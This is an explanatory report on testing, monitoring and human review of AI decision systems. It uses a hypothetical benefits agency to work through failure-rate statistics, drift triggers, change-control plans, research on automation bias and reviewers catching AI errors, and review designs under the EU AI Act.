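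Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident, the testers look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 test cases without a failure, testers can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,750 cases if one fails.

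The rule requires independent cases drawn from the conditions of use. A hundred claims reworded thirty times each do not count as 3,000 independent cases, because a fault that affects one version of a claim is likely to affect the others. Similarly, 3,000 claims from the capital's main office would not support a conclusion about rural offices. Testers also have to recognise a failure, which is easy for an unauthorised stoppage but difficult for an invalid claim that nobody investigates.

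A large random sample can include too few people from a small group to measure that group's failure rate precisely. If 2% of claimants receive disability payments, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 60 of them. If none of those 60 cases has a failure, the agency can conclude only that the group's failure rate is below about 5%, fifty times the limit for claimants as a whole. The agency would have to sample such groups separately.

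Developers also need a new test sample after they correct a fault that the old one revealed. If they run the same 3,000 cases again, a clean result no longer supports the 1-in-1,000 figure, because they have adjusted the system to those cases.

### After release

No test before release covers every later change, so the deployer has to keep measuring. The most informative figures usually arrive last. The benefits agency might monitor these:

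| What to monitor | When it is known | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or impossible entries | Same day | A broken data feed or a new form |
| Number of flags and spread of scores | Within a week | Different claims, or a fault in the inputs |
| Share of flags that caseworkers reject | Within weeks | A less accurate model, or different habits among caseworkers |
| Share of flags that investigations confirm | After two months or more | Lost calibration |
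| Invalid claims in a random check of unflagged ones | After two months or more | New kinds of invalid claim that the model misses |
| Successful appeals | After many months | Wrongful stoppages |

The early figures are ambiguous. When invalid claims fall from 5% to 2%, the number of flags in setting A drops only from about 260 to 219 a week, which a manager might put down to a quiet month. The investigation results show the change much more clearly, since about 59 of 200 flags would have been right before it and only 28 after. But payroll records take two months to arrive, and by then caseworkers would have handled about 1,900 flags with an outdated figure on their screens.

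The agency should set its triggers before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. For example, it could investigate whenever fewer than 45 out of 200 flags prove right. If nothing had changed, chance would set off this trigger in about 1% of checks, but a fall in the share of correct flags to 14% would almost certainly set it off. Errors among unflagged claims are harder to detect. A random check of 1,000 unflagged claims in setting A would find about 12 invalid ones on average, but the number could range from 5 to 19 by chance alone.

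A trigger also needs a planned response. A minor trigger might start an investigation, and a serious one might lead the agency to switch to a simpler rule or suspend the model. If the agency paid all claims for a week instead of using setting A, it would pay at most about 77 more invalid claims. At the nine-to-one ratio, this does as much harm as eight or nine wrongful stoppages, so the agency can suspend the model on suspicion and investigate afterwards. Suspension is riskier for a hospital, where a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed may die, so the hospital needs a replacement such as more frequent checks by nurses.

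Following complaints from nurses, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Staff can notice problems that no one thought to measure, so they need an easy way to report them and someone with the authority to switch the system off.

### Managing updates

Retraining can correct a drift in performance, but it also creates a system that nobody has tested. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices get approval for certain updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, which the FDA kept in a new edition in August 2025:

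1. A description of each planned change, such as retraining the model on new data from the same kind of scanner.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks, separately and combined.

Under the protocol described in the 2024 edition, the manufacturer states what will trigger retraining, such as observed data drift, and sets the criteria for success beforehand. It keeps test data separate from development data. If an update fails these criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the result and does not release the update. Significant changes outside the plan usually require a new application.

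The manufacturer has to compare each update with both the previous version and the original device. This prevents a slow decline. If each update were compared only with the previous version and allowed to be one percentage point worse, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without any of them failing its test.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how developers followed such a plan to update Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers checked that the update did not perform worse for particular groups of patients.

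Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) that the AI Act already allows plans of this kind, and that the European Commission has proposed adding them to EU law on medical devices. At present, an update may require a new conformity assessment, and many manufacturers avoid the cost by leaving their models unchanged after release, which can leave patients with an outdated model. However, the plans cover only changes that the manufacturer can foresee, so they are a poor fit for systems that learn continuously. Freyer and colleagues observe that the plans' flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

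The benefits agency could adopt a similar plan without a regulator. The plan might allow yearly retraining on randomly checked claims, provided the new model finds at least 80% of invalid claims and wrongly flags no more than 10% of valid ones, overall and in each main group of claimants. New variables, a different threshold or use for another benefit would require a full assessment. Before each release, the agency would run the new version alongside the old one, without using the new version's results in decisions, and examine the claims that the two classify differently.

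It would also have to tell its caseworkers what had changed. A caseworker who has learned that flags on self-employed claimants are usually wrong may keep dismissing them after an update has fixed the problem.

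## How well people catch AI errors

To keep wrongful stoppages to 500 a year, the benefits agency's caseworkers would have to catch 47% of wrong flags in setting B and 95% in setting A. Experiments provide some evidence on whether people can do this, but their results vary widely. Part of the confusion comes from conflating reviewers' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones with their readiness to accept whatever the system recommends.

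### Two opposite mistakes

Automation bias can make people do the wrong thing or overlook something. For example, a caseworker might stop a valid payment because a system wrongly flagged it. A doctor might miss a bleed on a head CT after relying on the tool, which had marked nothing, instead of checking the scan carefully.

The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. A caseworker who releases every payment after seeing several absurd flags will never wrongly stop one, but will also pay every invalid claim.

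Radiologists can trust AI too much or too little, according to two 2023 experiments cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experienced radiologists were misled less, but they were still misled. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI that was right. A hospital that only warns its doctors against trusting the AI could therefore lose some of the benefit of the AI's correct advice.

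### Ability and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which researchers developed for problems such as reading radar screens, distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones and their readiness to override. It assumes that each output looks more or less doubtful to the reviewer, who overrides every output that looks more doubtful than a personal cut-off. Wrong outputs look more doubtful on average, but the two groups overlap. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides.

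If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, the reviewer's ability is

**d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)**

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. The position of the cut-off is a separate quantity, and moving it changes both rates in the same direction.

In *EduPanel*, for example, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve experts to check an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after replacing some ratings with wrong ones. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Since z(0.44) is −0.15 and z(0.10) is −1.28, the experts' d′ was about 1.13.

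Suppose the agency's caseworkers had the same ability in setting A and differed only in how ready they were to accept a flag.

| Readiness to accept | Wrong flags caught | Correct flags rejected | Valid payments stopped | Flagged invalid claims released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, as in the experiment | 44% | 10% | 5,320 | 400 |
| Neutral | 71% | 29% | About 2,700 | About 1,100 |
| Low | 95% | 69% | 500 | About 2,750 |

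Only the last group stays within the limit of 500, and it does so by releasing more than two-thirds of the invalid claims the model found. In setting B, equally able caseworkers could meet the limit while rejecting only about 12% of correct flags, or 290 claims. Setting A therefore needs much better reviewers, because only making the current ones more willing to reject flags would leave the system almost useless.

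The share of flags that caseworkers accept cannot show whether the problem is their ability to tell correct flags from wrong ones or their cut-off for accepting a flag. A general warning that the system makes mistakes may only move the cut-off. New evidence, such as information from a call to the claimant, can help caseworkers tell correct flags from wrong ones.

### Experts and planted errors

In the teaching-video experiment, the experts first rated twelve videos on ten criteria each, without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but did not mention having planted errors. The 26 usable errors were each at least two points off on a five-point scale. Experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

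Real errors may be harder to catch, because Dong and colleagues kept only planted errors that someone could verify from the video itself. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

The experts revised their ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. Keeping their rating was usually the right response to a planted error, because they had decided on it before they saw the AI's score. Only about one in six of the revisions in those cases moved toward the false score.

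Most review processes lack this protection. A caseworker who first sees a claim with the flag already on it has no earlier judgement to keep. If they find the flag odd but do nothing, a wrongful stoppage could go ahead.

### Discriminatory advice

In 2024, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, proceeded in three steps:

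1. They asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to do sums for five minutes and to play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay.
2. They trained models to predict from personal data who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.
3. They showed 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries 12 pairs of these applicants each. The hiring staff chose whom to employ for the sums, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

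In the third step, 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so a participant could see when a woman lost points for her gender. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

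Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The advice still affected their choices. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the preference for Germans. With the generic AI, which favoured men strongly and also favoured Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians.

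Gaudeul and colleagues attribute their results to algorithm aversion and reject automation bias as an explanation. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, whether they had the fair or the unfair version. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a later summary from the Commission, reports that people were just as likely to follow the unfair AI as the fair one, but leaves out the finding of aversion. A reader of the summary could easily conclude that the professionals had followed the AI blindly. In signal detection terms, they were reluctant to accept any advice and did not distinguish fair advice from unfair advice.

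The experiment doesn't show that they were unable to do so. The generic models predicted performance more accurately than the fair ones (about 92% against 85%, although the researchers did not check this on separate data), and the professionals' pay rewarded performance, so they had a financial reason to follow discriminatory advice. The experiment therefore tested whether people will resist unfair advice that serves their interests, which is a realistic question for a bank. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, professionals saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

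#### Shortlists from a biased AI

People followed the AI much more closely in a 2025 study of résumé screening. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues analyzed data from 528 participants in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men with equally good résumés. The fifth was unqualified, so that the researchers could exclude participants who were not paying attention.

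The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and varied how biased they were. They based the moderate level of bias on the preferences of real language models. They analysed 1,526 decisions after exclusions, which were partly due to an error in some of the recommendations. The table gives their estimates for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
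|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

With moderate bias, the participants reproduced the AI's preferences almost exactly. Wilson said in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless the biases were obvious. The paper's results suggest that even obvious bias deterred only some of them. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias changed choices by an average of about 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, and by about 49 points when it went against them. People may be better at noticing the kind of bias they expect.

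The participants were online volunteers, and most had little or no experience of hiring. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't lead to a worse shortlist. Participants may have used its recommendations to break a tie, which would help explain why they followed it more than the European professionals did. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this or rule it out.

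The résumé study also shows a problem that better reviewers would not fix. No single shortlist was wrong, and the discrimination appears only when someone compares many of them. Similarly, a caseworker at the benefits agency could judge every flag correctly without noticing that the model flags tenants twice as often as homeowners.

### People and AI together

Hundreds of experiments have compared people, AI and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

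The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Two tasks from the same experiment illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

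Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers become less useful as AI improves, unless they have information the AI lacks.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, but an October 2026 update suggests that the problem was not fading. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35).

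The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance on its own. Another reason is that AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, they were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but other features of those experiments could be responsible.

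#### When the AI is wrong

These averages don't measure how often people catch AI errors, because people can improve by adopting the AI's correct answers without noticing any of its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined the two effects separately. They took questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, had little confidence, and showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations.

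The AI's help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong. The 5.3-point rise was not statistically significant, and with only 122 test questions, it could reflect a small real gain or none at all. People also tended to focus on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

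The AI got about 31% of all the questions wrong, but the questions it got wrong and people working alone got right made up only 8.9% of the total. Most of its errors were therefore on questions that people also got wrong. The participants were not specialists, and experts might have done better on the scientific questions. But experts checking a stronger model could face the same difficulty.

### Courts, child welfare and hospitals

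The evidence from courts is different. Some US judges see a statistical score of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on the tools that produce these scores, including the first randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

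Other studies in the review also found frequent overrides. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. This is only partly reassuring because the tools are fairly weak, with AUROCs ranging from 0.64 to 0.73 in one systematic review. Judges have good reason to depart from these tools' scores and might behave differently with a much more accurate system.

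Frequent overrides do not necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges who received algorithmic recommendations and found that only some made better decisions than the algorithm. These judges seem to have used relevant facts that the algorithm lacked. For example, they were less likely to release people charged with violence against an adult or people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The other judges were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although this is a poor predictor of how someone will behave before trial. In Virginia, judges also departed from algorithmic recommendations in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences.

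Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of possible neglect. For a time, the software miscalculated some of the scores, which provided a rare test of whether staff notice wrong ones. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the caller's account and could consult other records.

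The hospital cases described earlier fit the same explanation. Doctors barely reduced the cost model's racial gap, which they could not see in any one patient's file, whereas nurses at the University of Michigan could hardly miss the large number of sepsis alerts on their wards. Staff can catch errors that show up in their own work but have difficulty catching errors that appear only across many cases.

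### Green's critique

Many laws assume that reviewers can do what the rules require. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined this assumption in 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. The others emphasise the decision-maker's discretion or call for meaningful human involvement. Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement of individual outputs, so his criticism does not extend to the wider arrangements that the AI Act also covers.

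His argument has four steps:

1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
3. The condition therefore leaves the risk in place but makes the algorithm look acceptable.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision.

If this is right, a rule that requires oversight can be worse than no rule, because without the rule the agency would have to defend the algorithm itself. Recent work on hiring supports the second step. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, by the researchers behind the résumé study, argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough, because people cannot adequately identify and correct the AI's biases.

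Green proposes two stages of "institutional oversight" rather than dropping human review and leaving decisions to algorithms. First, an agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency may not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, no matter who reviews the results. Second, the agency must publish its justification and wait for public review and approval before using the algorithm. The benefits agency would then have to show before launch that its caseworkers can catch 47% of wrong flags in setting B, whereas at present it might discover after launch that they cannot.

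#### Replies to Green

One reply is that reviewers sometimes succeed. The better judges and the staff in Allegheny County did, probably because they had relevant information that the system lacked. These cases are evidence against the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but much weaker evidence against Green's proposal, which allows human review wherever there is evidence that it works. Because success depends on the task and on what the reviewer knows, an agency also has reason to collect that evidence for its own system.

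Another reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. Someone about to lose a benefit may have a right to be heard, and it can matter to them that a person has considered their circumstances. Green accepts much of this. He cites arguments that justice for individuals requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them, and notes that automated decisions threaten due process when people get no notice and no real chance to challenge them.

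This reply is convincing when the claimant can speak to someone who can change the result. It doesn't justify a caseworker's signature on a file if the claimant never hears about the review, since that protects neither accuracy nor dignity. A hearing can improve accuracy as well as protect dignity, because the claimant may explain something missing from the records. If a law grants the hearing as a right, the agency owes it even to claimants whose cases the model judges correctly.

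Under Green's alternative, an agency can write an empty justification as easily as a caseworker can approve a flag without reading the file. Few members of the public have the time or knowledge to examine the justification, but journalists, courts and claimants' groups can scrutinise one published document far more easily than thousands of individual approvals.

### From experiments to years of routine work

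Errors are usually much more common in experiments than at work. In the teaching-video study, about a quarter of the outputs used to measure detection were wrong. Suppose a doctor with the same catch rate of 44% and false alarm rate of 10% reviews 2,000 outputs a year from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time. The doctor would catch about 9 of the 20 errors but would also object to 198 correct outputs, so about 96% of the objections would be mistaken. After a few months, a reasonable doctor would object less often and then miss more of the real errors.

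In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching cluttered images miss more objects when the objects are rare. Their volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues attributed the change mainly to people needing stronger evidence before they reported an object, not to a loss of ability.

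The rarity of errors is less of a problem at the benefits agency (setting B), because 28% of the flags there are wrong. With the same two rates, about 63% of a caseworker's overrides would be right, enough for overriding to seem worthwhile. The bigger concerns for the agency are the number of files and how much its caseworkers can find out.

Training and experience help only partly. In the mammogram experiment, even experienced radiologists did much worse when the supposed AI was wrong. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did. Experiments with such people may therefore underestimate how much employed staff benefit from AI, but this is not direct evidence of how well staff catch errors.

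A more reliable system can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Doing the same task for a long time has a similar effect. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Neither experiment shows what happens over several years, when staff have time to learn a system's weaknesses and get used to its strengths.

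Whether people learn to catch AI errors depends on feedback. A radiologist may find out from a later scan that the AI missed a tumour. A caseworker who releases a payment seldom hears whether the claim was valid, and can work for years without finding out which overrides were mistakes. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no such feedback about the AI's performance or their own.

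There is little direct evidence about the long term. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their 2026 estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention. The decline in Virginia suggests that reliance on a system does not always grow with time, but this evidence comes from a single sentencing tool whose advice judges were free to ignore. An agency that needs to know how often its own staff catch AI errors will have to measure it.

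## Designing and testing human review

Article 14 of the AI Act lists what the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider has to design the system so that they can do it. The last column shows what each point could mean for the benefits agency.

| Point | People must be able to | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour | A page of instructions with error rates, and a weekly count of flags |
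| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Practice on files with wrong flags |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A frequency and the grounds for the flag on the screen |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | A release button that takes effect at once |
| (e) | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A manager who can suspend flagging while payments continue |

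The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) finds the list of oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act uneven. The list names a stop button but leaves "understanding" vague, and it singles out automation bias although exhausted or unmotivated reviewers also miss errors. It also doesn't mention the system's inputs. A caseworker may read a score correctly and still decide wrongly because they don't know it was calculated without the latest payroll records.

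### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

- **Causal power:** they can do something that changes the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and to choose an action that reduces it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which a severely tired person may be unable to do.
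- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

A button that releases held payments gives a caseworker no causal power if a supervisor reverses every release. A caseworker with causal power and good information will still fail if the job is so monotonous that their attention drifts, or if they want to please a manager who judges staff by how many payments they stop. Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well but hardly deals with intentions, because the law regulates people's actions more than their motives.

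On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the outcome. So an agency that gives caseworkers no real choice has little justification for blaming them. People seem to sense this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

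The conditions help explain why a review process fails, but they don't define how much power or knowledge is enough. Sterz and colleagues leave that to be determined by context. In the benefits example, the required catch rate sets the standard.

### Three layers of oversight

A reviewer who meets all four conditions still sees only one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish at least three layers of oversight:

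| Layer | In radiology | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | A radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report | A caseworker releases a wrongly flagged payment |
| Systemic | A developer notices drift over many scans and retrains the model | An analyst notices that the model flags tenants twice as often as homeowners |
| Compliance | A compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining | A legal officer suspends a model that discriminates |

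The layers have to pass information to each other. A caseworker who sees six odd flags from the same employer can release the six payments, but someone else has to repair the payroll feed. When Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that two people who shared responsibility would each leave the work to the other. An agency that adds a second reviewer should therefore write down what each reviewer has to check.

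### Ways of arranging a review

The order in which a reviewer sees the file and the system's output affects which mistakes they make.

| Design | Intended effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | The reviewer starts from the system's output and saves time | The output draws attention to evidence that agrees with it |
| Own judgement first | The output cannot influence the first impression | People often keep their first judgement even when the system is right |
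| Forced reflection | The reviewer has to think about the case for some time before deciding | People accept the system less |
| Explanations | The reviewer can check the grounds for the output | Results are inconsistent |
| Independent judgements, with a second person to break ties | Nobody has to judge the quality of the advice | It takes more staff, and does worse when the system is wrong |

Reviewers usually see the system's advice before they form their own judgment. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then notices mainly the facts that support it. Forcing reviewers to reflect seems to reduce this effect only partly.

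#### Independent judgement with a tie-breaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the last design in the table, in which a person and the AI assess a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, decides.

Berger and colleagues used ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They simulated the tie-break design, which nobody had worked under, by taking every possible pair of answers that people had given without AI. They then compared the results with those of people who had received AI advice.

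The tie-break design was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. Four of the datasets also included advice with explanations, in 16 variants. The tie-break design was more accurate than 11 of these, roughly as accurate as two and less accurate than three. Those three all came from a task in which people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. On their own, they were right only 51% of the time, so the tie-breaker was little better than chance. Among dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not improve accuracy, whereas the tie-break design raised it by 3 points.

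The gain came from the cases, about a third of the total, in which a person's own judgement conflicted with the AI's.

| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 100 | 21 | 13 |
| Final answer correct with AI advice | 34% | 80% |
| Final answer correct with a tie-breaker | 71% | 47% |

People who received AI advice mostly kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, so they rejected most of its correct advice as well as most of its wrong advice. They ended up with the correct answer in about 18 of these 34 conflicts, compared with about 21 for the tie-break design.

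The design therefore depends on the AI usually being right, as it was in 77% of all cases. When the AI was wrong, the tie-break design was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less than people working alone. It detected positive cases, such as cancers, better than advice did in every dataset, but recognised negative cases better in only half of the datasets.

The benefit also depends on people's skill. In the five datasets where the researchers could compare individuals, the weakest third of people gained 8 points over AI advice and the strongest third gained 1.9. A weak tie-breaker made results slightly worse than advice alone. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff break ties, since they would see only the disputed cases.

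#### Calculating the accuracy

If a person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of the tie-break design is

**pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap**

With people who are right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 85% of the time:

1. The first person and the AI are both right in 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of cases.
2. The AI is wrong but both people are right in 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 9.6%.
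3. The first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right in 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 13.6%.

The total is 91.2%, better than the person or the AI alone. A second person is needed whenever only one of them is right, which happens in 12% + 17% = 29% of cases. In the ten datasets, this rate ranged from 22% for book reviews to 49% for hotel reviews.

In practice, a case that misleads the AI often misleads people too, which is why the tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time. If people are still right in 80% of all cases but in only half of those the AI gets wrong, the design's accuracy falls to about 87%. That is only two points above the AI alone, and the agency may not think the gain is worth the extra staff.

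#### When one error is worse than the other

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which does not suit an agency that accepts the nine-to-one ratio. Under the tie-break rule, a wrong flag counts as a vote against the claimant, so it leads to a stoppage if either caseworker also makes a mistake.

The agency could instead stop a payment only if two caseworkers separately conclude that the claim is invalid. Article 14 similarly bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification match until two competent people have each confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for purposes such as policing and border control where it would be disproportionate.

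This table compares the rules for setting B. It assumes that caseworkers correctly judge 80% of valid claims and 80% of invalid claims, make independent errors and take 30 minutes per review. Total harm counts a wrong payment as one unit and a wrongful stoppage as nine, and includes the 2,500 invalid claims that the model misses.

| Rule for flagged claims | Wrongful stoppages | Flagged invalid claims released | Hours a year | Total harm |
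|---|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker decides | 190 | 500 | 1,725 | 4,710 |
| A second caseworker breaks ties | 342 | 100 | 2,355 | 5,678 |
| Two caseworkers must agree to stop | 38 | 900 | 2,820 | 3,742 |

The tie-break rule results in the fewest total mistakes on flagged claims, but it does more harm than paying everyone (5,000 units). Requiring two caseworkers to agree does the least harm. A hospital screening for brain bleeds might reach the opposite conclusion, because missing a bleed is usually worse than a needless second look.

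None of these rules makes judgements independent if caseworkers receive only flagged claims, because they then know that the model flagged every claim they review. The agency would have to mix in unflagged claims without telling caseworkers which are which. Adding one unflagged claim for each flagged one in setting B would take another 1,725 hours. If the agency chose the unflagged claims at random, reviewing them would also provide the check of unflagged claims recommended earlier.

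### Workload

At 30 minutes a case, reviewing every flag once takes 6,750 hours a year in setting A and 1,725 in setting B. If a full-time caseworker spends 1,500 hours a year on files, setting A needs four and a half caseworkers and setting B slightly more than one. An agency that staffed for setting B and then chose setting A would leave its caseworkers less than eight minutes a file, which might be enough to read the claim but probably not to call the claimant.

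AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes much further in a non-binding guide to Article 14. In its example of a system that proposes aid for families, an official validates every proposal. Validating 100,000 claims this way would take 50,000 hours, the work of about 33 full-time caseworkers. The benefits agency could more plausibly review every flag and only a sample of the automatic payments.

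In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses.

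The workshops involved only four small groups. The preference is reasonable for exam grades but harder to apply to stopped payments, because each claimant is entitled to proper consideration. If caseworkers can't examine every flag properly, the agency should raise the threshold so that the system flags fewer cases.

### Authority, incentives and feedback

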